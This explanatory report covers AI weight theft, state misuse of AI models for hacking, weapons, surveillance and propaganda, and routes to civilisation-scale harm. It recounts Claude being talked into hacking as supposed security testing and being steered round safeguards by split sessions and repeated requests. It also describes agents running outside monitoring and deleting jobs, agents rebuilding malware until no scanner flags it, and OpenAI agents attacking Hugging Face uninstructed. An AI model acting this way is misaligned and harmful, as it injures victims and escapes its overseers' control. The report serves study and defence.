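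Anthropic expects the risk of weight theft to grow because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and because better models make attackers more capable faster than defenders can adapt. It also thinks its campaign against resellers and copiers makes stealing the weights more attractive by closing off other ways to get a model's abilities.

Anthropic recommends stronger security than it has. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. But Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer stopped to add protection while the others carried on,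 the least careful companies would set the pace.

Lisa Thiergart gave a similar estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, before the Financial Times published its story. She thought most frontier developers were between finishing level two and solidly reaching level three, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level four. She stressed that this was her own guess and that no developer states its level publicly.

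### The public record of theft

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved files about computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the indictment. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Beijing company offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own AI company in China, and did not tell Google about either job. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he were at work.

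According to The Cipher Brief, Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. PixelMind AI reports that a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage in January 2026. The convictions concerned trade secrets, not model weights, but the case shows that an ordinary employee could take valuable material from one of the world's best-defended companies for a year without hacking. RAND's third level is partly intended to stop employees like him.

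Model weights have leaked before, though not through any known state operation. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

A less certain case comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. TIME reported in April 2025 that officials and data-centre operators had told its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, about an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. It is unclear from this account who the attackers were or whether they took any weights. A former OpenAI researcher also told the Harrises about two weaknesses through which a state could steal weights, one of which had remained unfixed for months after it was reported internally. OpenAI said the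 claims appeared outdated.

No public case shows a state taking a frontier model's weights. The Financial Times' story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had done so, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. But on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies and so has fuller access to some frontier models than the US government does. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI laboratories. Arnold's claim is more confident than Wiblin's, but targeting is easier to believe than theft, because intelligence services can target a company for years without getting what they want.

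The lack of a public case is stronger evidence against these suspicions if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If four out of five such thefts would have come to light by now, the lack of a public case should lower that estimate to about 9%. If only one in five would have, it should lower the estimate only to about 29%.

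Few thefts of model weights are likely to become public. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, since discovery would close the way in. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A company that discovers a theft may keep it secret to protect an investigation or its reputation.

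Anthropic's recent record also shows that a well-funded developer can miss what happens on its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they had no permission to use. They had access to Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic closed the gap on the day it heard. rud.is recounts another incident, in which AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on a group of very sensitive machines. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, which a careful spy would not have done.

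The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that model weights have not been stolen. Alibaba and the other Chinese companies would have had little reason to go to such trouble to collect Claude's answers if they already had its weights. But an intelligence service that stole a model might well keep it for its own hackers and share it with no company, and outsiders would then see no sign of the theft. The record therefore makes it unlikely that Chinese developers are routinely working with stolen American weights, but it is little help in judging whether a spy agency has a copy.

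### Why better security slows research

The early steps cost relatively little. In 2024, RAND listed several measures that developers could take within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and watching for dishonest insiders. Developers had not widely adopted any of these measures at the time.

The measures against states interfere much more with daily work. Researchers constantly load a model's weights, alter them and study the results, so every restriction on access forces some of them to wait for permission or go without. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks software that lets people experiment on a model without being able to copy it could considerably ease the conflict between security and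 research.

Isolating computers slows research in a different way, because someone has to inspect whatever crosses the boundary, including programs that researchers bring in and results they send to colleagues. A developer also needs its models online to earn money from them. In 2024, RAND saw no ready-made way to serve customers at security level five and called for new hardware to make it possible.

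Vetting suppliers takes time too, and limits the choice of equipment. The Harrises found that many critical data-centre parts come mostly or entirely from Chinese factories, and some of these parts already had waiting lists of several years. To protect research ideas at the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add intensive background checks and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Such rules would make it harder to hire people and exchange ideas, and fast research depends on both.

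Anthropic has already put off some research and product work to strengthen its security. In April 2026, it began a company-wide security drive that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to working on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Ynet reports that a spokesperson has since said the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks while it strengthened security.

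Anthropic presents decisions to strengthen security as a form of pacing inside one company. The description fits, because the developer accepts slower progress for the sake of safety, just as it does when it spends longer on testing. Unlike most other kinds of restraint, stronger security also makes the developer's lead harder to steal.

### Calls for government help

A developer cannot reach the upper security levels quickly, however much it spends. Arnold points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Edouard Harris warned that companies might end up with dozens of data centres that nobody can rebuild to the necessary standard. A company that waits until it has a model that a major state would mount an operation to steal will therefore have started too late.

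This is one reason many specialists want the American government involved. Rosen says developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and from the government's own security experts. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national programme to reach the top of the scale.

Others want to require the companies to act. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they managed insider threats and whether they had a policy for reporting security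 threats to the government (Banks, 2026).

According to Arnold's summary, opponents of new rules reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves and that regulation would slow American innovation. A developer loses money if someone steals its model, but if the thief uses it to attack a hospital or a power grid, most of the damage falls on other people. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

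Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. The effect would depend heavily on the security level Congress chose. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably reach level three with a fairly short delay, since they are already close to it. RAND thought level five was unattainable in 2024, and parts of it may take years to build, so requiring it would stop frontier training in the United States for a long time.

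## What hostile states have used AI models for

Hackers, weapons engineers and police officers in hostile states have used AI models through resellers and disguised accounts, or by downloading open-weight models. No public case shows a state running a stolen frontier model. The most detailed account is a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on recent misuse of Claude. Microsoft, Google, several security firms and the American government have also published evidence, but nearly all of it is about hacking, so public knowledge of misuse for weapons, surveillance and propaganda depends heavily on Anthropic.

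### Espionage

In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers were using generative AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* (2024). One group they named, Forest Blizzard, has links to Russian military intelligence. In late 2025, Google found that attackers were using AI to speed up researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware, according to text reposted by the security blog CyberBivash (2026).

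In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign in which its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from scanning networks to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in only a handful of times per attempt. Anthropic had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers built a framework that let Claude use existing hacking tools, and they supervised the work, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. They got Claude to take part by describing the operation as security testing.

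The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), but Anthropic said the model worked far faster than a human team could.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, but no independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the group and which organisations the group had attacked. Anthropic's account of what Claude did is easier to trust than its attribution, because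 the company had its own records of Claude's side of the operation.

The September 2026 report describes a Russian operation, labelled GTG-20006, that automated even more of the work around a break-in. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. AI agents researched the targets, sent deceptive emails, watched for recipients who fell for them and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

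The hackers stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic is not the only source on the campaign, since Microsoft had separately described the group's attacks on hotel guests' devices in July.

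### Why automatic rebuilding costs defenders more

Security software recognises much malware by its signature, a distinctive pattern in the program's code. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products had started to recognise its malware. When one did, the agents altered the program, rebuilt it and checked again, repeating this until no product flagged it.

Signatures protect people partly by wasting attackers' time. A security company writes a signature once and sends it to millions of computers, and the attackers then have to pay skilled programmers to produce something new. Suppose defenders need ten days to recognise a new version and attackers then need thirty days to write the next one. The malware works undetected for ten days in every forty, or a quarter of the time. If agents can rebuild it in one day, it works for ten days in every eleven, or about 91% of the time. To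 get back to a quarter, the defenders would have to recognise each new version within eight hours.

These figures are invented. Anthropic does not report how long the rebuilt malware survived, and says only that attackers can stay ahead of defenders this way "at least in theory". Rebuilding also changes a program's appearance more than its behaviour, so security software that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as somebody exporting a whole mailbox at night, may still catch it.

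Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wants organisations to rely less on detection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he argues that they should remove every feature, connection and stored credential that people don't need, so that intruders have less to attack. He points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. His approach would work against both old and new malware, though staff and customers would lose some conveniences.

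### Artex and the spread of ready-made tools

The Chinese and Russian groups built their own systems for directing agents. Since July 2026, hackers have been able to download a ready-made one called Artex. Its author, whom The Record identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, said he meant it for authorised tests of an organisation's defences. Artex relies on an external AI model of the user's choice, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT.

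Most of the attacker-run copies of Artex that the FBI examined used Chinese models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular because they were capable and cheap, and had no visible safeguards when a user described the work as security testing. Most of these attacks would therefore continue even if American developers banned every attacker they found. Li took Artex down in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate.

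In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' use of agents as early experiments, "not yet observed at scale". By October, Microsoft was describing a campaign against hundreds of organisations. It said that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used Artex to attack a backup service run by the IT company ConnectWise. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the group then made 2,900 attempts a minute to sign in to the systems of ConnectWise's customers. ConnectWise's chief executive accepted the attribution and China's embassy rejected it.

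TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using...* reports that, a month later, Microsoft added more state groups to the list of Artex users. They included North Korean hackers and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group best known for breaking into American telephone companies.

On 4 December, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex against the American government. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* summarises the story. The hackers reportedly got into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Agriculture Department, and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Officials told the newspaper they were now "more confident" that the hackers had ties to China, but it remained unclear how serious any of the breaches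 were. China's embassy denied the accusation.

The case is weaker than the headlines suggest because it rests on officials speaking to a newspaper, and none of the agencies had publicly named a culprit by that evening. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's public alert about Artex did not link the tool to these breaches. The Associated Press had earlier quoted an official as saying the intruders in the CIA's system reached no classified information.

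China-linked hackers were also breaking into American government systems long before Artex existed. CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* (2026) describes a separate campaign that, according to the Justice Department, began in 2018 and continued into 2026. But Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists found the recent cluster of simultaneous intrusions unusual and thought AI was making it much easier for Chinese hackers to get in.

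CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said on 30 November that tools like Artex use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but let attackers work faster and against more organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. According to Roth, this matters for smaller targets because skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable victims, so an obscure company faced little more than crude automated scans. Attackers can now use an agent to search that company's forgotten websites and old software too.

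### Weapons

Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally learned about foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could instead read the requests engineers made as they worked. Its September report describes six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. Its members used Claude instead of software engineers to write and test the programs that steer a missile in flight. They ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and split it across sessions, and some got through.

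The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the engineers asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that runs without Claude. The group was in northern Yemen, most of which the Iranian-backed Houthi movement controls, but Anthropic does not say whom the group worked for.

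A researcher in China used Claude to build planning software for suppressing air defences, which means jamming or destroying the radars and missiles that protect an area from aircraft. The software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work, then ranked targets by attack priority. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and batteries of American-made Patriot missiles. Account data and the content of the work linked the researcher to Chinese military research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic does not report that China's armed forces have adopted the software.

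The Russian drone project had the weakest connection to a government. A small team used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained its image-recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine and used a point in Donetsk as its demonstration target. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the developers were freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claims of funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state programmes. The developers used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of their requests to Claude would have raised no suspicion.

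Other users wanted help with writing and research. A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. An Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting American warships from public information, including personnel names from the captions of military photographs.

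Claude probably helped much more in some of these cases than in others. China's military institutes have plenty of engineers, so Claude mainly saved them time. A small group in Yemen may have no other way to get the same help. The Yemeni group's failed launch shows that it still had serious problems after Claude's help, but also that its work had gone beyond computer files.

### Surveillance and propaganda

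Security services have used Claude mostly for office work that once needed many analysts. A Chinese unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from several teams to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members. In another Chinese case, a user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude translated the replies and advised on the conversation. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

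In Iran, a security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often agreed to write profiling software. In a Chinese case, it refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user asked again, and named ten private citizens for the police to control. Anthropic does not report any later arrests, but it would be unlikely to see them if they happened.

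Governments that the United States does not usually treat as hostile have also used AI models for propaganda and surveillance. Anthropic linked one covert propaganda operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and the surveillance system in Mali came from a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service.

AI has made propaganda cheaper to write, but most of it reaches almost nobody. Anthropic rated its cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to a single community, to six, for the widest spread and impact. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached level four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Three Iranian propaganda operations reached level three because channels, including some aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, spread their material on several platforms. These operations also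 attributed false claims to Western research institutes to seem more credible. Networks of fake accounts usually failed to find an audience, which state media already had. Even so, one post on a Russian state outlet's channel that matched Claude's text had only about 2,000 views.

### Attempts, uplift and harm

Reports of hacking with AI often lead with the number of organisations that attackers targeted, which is usually much larger than the number they are known to have breached.

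| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | about 30 | a handful |
| GTG-20006, linked to Russia | over 20 | at least 8 |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | over 2,250 | at least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese group using Artex | over 200 | at least 9 |

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports the security firms' counts of successful breaches, from Huntress for ConnectWise and from CrowdStrike for Vapor Panda. These counts imply success rates of at least 7% and 4%, respectively. Other accounts don't clearly separate attempted breaches from successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers, whereas Microsoft described attempted sign-ins. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns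 ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts take almost no effort, since 7% of 2,250 is still more than 150 victims. But Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't prove the hackers took any data.

Uplift is harder to measure than breaches, because nobody knows what the attackers would have achieved without AI. The best evidence comes from inexperienced users. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used AI agents to search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group targeted roughly 50 organisations. A few years ago, such an operation would have looked like the work of a well-funded intelligence service.

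Yet Anthropic does not tie the group to a government body, and the group's members concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign spying operation. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence that a state was behind it. If so, identifying attackers will become harder just as governments are making more accusations.

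One of the year's most disruptive state cyberattacks may not have needed AI. In October, hackers took control of commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites across France, spoiling food and starting at least 15 fires. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and one supermarket owner thought the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Iran called the accusation baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

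Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said Iran had used a Chinese AI model in the attack, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence. Security experts told Reuters the attack looked easy, and the manufacturer of many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Ordinary hacking can do a lot of damage to equipment like that, so the scale of the damage is not evidence that AI was involved.

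### How far to trust the companies' reports

A developer can see only what happens on its own service, so company reports probably understate how much hostile states use open-weight models. The Chinese air-defence researcher, for example, was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

The developers also catch some users more easily than others. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. More careful agencies would be harder to identify, so the known cases may make state users look clumsier than they are.

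Anthropic chose which cases to publish and says they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It does not say how many similar cases it left out, so readers cannot use the report to estimate how common state misuse is or whether it is growing.

Anthropic's report contains admissions that a company would rather not make. Claude helped write missile software, and in one Chinese surveillance case it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the accounts of what Claude did more believable, even though developers benefit from looking vigilant and nearly every case in the report ends with a ban. The attributions are no stronger for them, since Anthropic withholds much of the evidence on who was responsible.

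Some evidence about hacking comes from outside the AI companies. According to Cyber Security News (2026), researchers at the security firm Hunt found files that a China-linked group had left exposed online, including the group's own logs of Claude Code and a DeepSeek model working together in a spying operation. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked AI Agent Campaign Hits Government Targets in Asia* (2026) reports that Hunt later found a second such campaign, whose targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. Security firms sell protection, which gives them a reason to sound alarmed, but Hunt, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several government agencies are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. It is now well established that Chinese state-linked hackers use AI agents, but the weapons cases have no comparable support from outside Anthropic.

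Tests of the models provide another check, because they do not depend on which cases a company publishes. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found an eight-month doubling in some cyber abilities. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Escalate* (2026), in a summary of the Five Eyes agencies' June warning, describes an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding new flaws. Such tests do not show that a state has used a model this way, but they make it hard to dismiss the reported cases as exaggeration, since the models clearly have the abilities that the reports describe.

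### Defenders with the same tools

Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from its investigation of the 2025 Chinese campaign. Organisations can also run agents against their own systems and fix the problems they find, which was the stated purpose of Artex. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency recommends regular tests of this general kind, with or without AI.

Agents may help defenders most with speed. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, too soon for most human teams to react. He suggests having agents gather the data and sort the alerts while people keep the critical decisions. This would still leave a delay when people must decide whether to shut something down.

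For now, the attackers' agents are also easy to notice. They make many requests in a short time and tend to access decoys, which are fake systems that no legitimate user would touch. Amazon's decoys recorded Artex agents for about a month, and the company judged with moderate confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible for them. Attackers could make their agents slower and harder to notice, but would then lose some of the speed that makes them useful.

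Finding flaws faster does not ensure that they are repaired. Hurried repairs can cause outages, and some equipment is too old to repair or belongs to people who don't know it is exposed. The hackers in France reached butchers' shops as well as supermarket chains, and few butchers have anyone to run a security agent or read its reports.

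## How misuse or accident could cause damage on the scale of a civilisation

In the known operations, hostile states have stolen email, tracked dissidents and helped engineers with missiles, but none of these operations has come close to bringing down a society. Damage on the scale of a civilisation would mean millions of deaths, or the loss of power, water or payments across whole countries for months. Most warnings are about an engineered disease, an attack on infrastructure, or AI agents that spread beyond anyone's control.

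All three need several steps to succeed in a row. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI instead makes one step certain and doesn't change the other four, the attack succeeds only about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real attackers can often retry a failed step, but the example illustrates why modest help with every step could be more dangerous than complete help with one.

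### An engineered disease

Someone trying to cause a pandemic would have to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the biological material, get the organism to work in a laboratory, produce it and release it. The pathogen would then have to spread from person to person.

AI models help most with the planning, which is mostly reading and reasoning. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports a test from May 2025 in which people planned tasks related to biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 succeeded 2.5 times as often. But the test measured plans on paper, and the model is now old. Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous research. It no longer says this about its current models because the evidence has become uncertain.

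Laboratory work also takes practical skill, much of which written instructions leave out, such as how to tell that a culture is unhealthy or why a procedure has stopped working. A model can suggest explanations, but somebody still has to carry out the work. Planning tests can't measure how much a model helps with this. Researchers have to give two similar groups the same harmless procedures, let only one group use the model, and count how many people in each group finish. Even a large gain among beginners would be little evidence of how much a model would help a state programme, whose staff are already trained.

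The five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involve working scientists, several of them with state backing.

| Research | Setting | What Claude did | Effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | Work planned for a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
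| How pox viruses evade immunity | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application | Allowed it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, for painkillers and other medicines | A state-supported programme | Helped build the catalogue and software to improve the molecules | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

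Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and all five projects have plausible peaceful uses. The bird flu research, for example, could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The virus has killed about half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it does not yet pass easily between people. A version that did would be extremely dangerous, regardless of who made it or why.

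Some details look more suspicious. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe the toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in quarterly reports. In the first case, the original application had proposed making the virus more harmful, but later documents described the changes as a loss of function. Anthropic infers from those documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Scientists may have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as competition, so none of this proves that anyone was building a weapon.

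The cases provide more evidence about access than about uplift. Some of the roughly 35 state-linked research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day sweep had notable potential for harm, though most did not. The company concluded that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but said the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. In the bird flu case, which Anthropic examined most closely for uplift, it judged that the help was mainly clerical.

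In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse. He is too generous about the first case, in which the operator of the reseller platform was back within days. But his broader judgement that the risks remain manageable fits the small uplift in the bird flu case.

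A state programme has already overcome many of the obstacles that stop a lone terrorist. The bird flu group probably had samples of the virus, and the pox application described access to high-containment laboratories. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme without language models. For a state, AI would therefore mostly save time, or let a smaller team do the same work, which would also make the programme easier to keep secret.

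A dangerous experiment can cause an outbreak even if no one intends to release a pathogen. Rogoff compares AI accidents with the still-unproven theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Anthropic likewise warns that research like that in the bird flu case can lead to harmful laboratory accidents. If AI lets more laboratories attempt such work, more accidents become possible.

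Defenders can still interrupt the process at several points. A developer can restrict its most capable biology models to approved users, governments can inspect and secure laboratories, and health services can detect an outbreak, isolate the sick and develop vaccines. AI may also speed up vaccine development. Access controls don't stop a state from misusing a model it runs itself, so the later defences matter more as capable open-weight models spread.

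### Failure of power, water or finance

An attack on infrastructure begins with a flaw in software, and AI has made flaws much easier to find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* reports that Anthropic's model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in tests. When Anthropic announced this in April 2026, 99% of them were still open to attack. Engineers without security training could ask the model in the evening for a way into a program and have a working attack the next morning.

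The AI critic Gary Marcus called Mythos only incrementally better than its predecessors. According to BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*, he cited the security company Aisle, which found that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. If Aisle is right, Mythos was less of a breakthrough than the publicity suggested, but attackers could also do much of this work with models that nobody can withdraw.

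Breaking into a power company's network does not necessarily give an attacker control of the power supply. The office computers hold email and bills, while other machines open and close switches. Well-run companies separate the two, and staff can often operate equipment by hand if the computers fail. Some devices lack such protection, as the attack on French refrigerators showed. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal network, who used Claude in several break-ins, claimed that they could control the current in an energy company's home chargers for electric cars. Anthropic reports this as the criminals' claim and describes no effect on the power supply.

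An attacker who wants to black out a whole country must succeed at many separate companies. These companies use different equipment, arranged in different ways, so a method that works at one may fail at the next. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls this diversity a defence in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. He points out that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to attack.

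AI makes obscurity a weaker defence because agents can easily study many unfamiliar systems. Anthropic found that attackers now have little trouble understanding unusual networks, and concluded that organisations can no longer rely on being obscure. A small water company once had some protection because a skilled attacker needed days to learn its old equipment and had better uses for the time. In an opinion article about Mythos, Fortune (2026) argued for funding the weakest parts of infrastructure, in sectors with few resources of their own.

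Attackers can also get around diversity by going through shared suppliers. In one case, a suspected ShinyHunters member broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In 2024, a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) cites that failure as evidence that many organisations depend on a few providers.

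The 2024 failure spread widely but did little lasting damage. The update kept computers from starting but did not destroy them, so technicians could remove it and restart the machines. To cause a collapse, an attack would have to spread as widely and also break things that take months to replace.

The scale of the damage depends largely on how fast people can make repairs. Suppose a country's crews can restore 20 damaged electrical substations a week. They would need two weeks to recover from an attack that disabled 40, but if it disabled 1,000, some areas would wait almost a year, or longer if crews ran out of spare parts or the attackers kept returning. Hospitals, water pumps and fuel stations can run on emergency generators for a while, but generators need fuel deliveries, which depend on transport and payments.

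An attacker could do lasting harm to the financial system by quietly corrupting bank records and their copies, leaving banks unsure which balances were right. A brief interruption would do less harm and need not destroy anyone's savings, because banks can restore lost records from copies. If records were corrupted, authorities could close markets and limit withdrawals. That would cause hardship and perhaps panic, but it would give them time to check the records.

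There is therefore strong evidence that models find flaws and that agents break into many organisations at once. The evidence that AI helps attackers cause a long, national failure of power, water or finance is weak, and none of the cases described here shows it. Backup controls, spare equipment and offline copies of records would limit the damage even if the attackers had better models than the defenders.

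### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without any person telling them to. They did not cause a disaster, but the incident is the best-documented example of agents coordinating outside their developer's control. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report from the company, and an outside investigation published the same day. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

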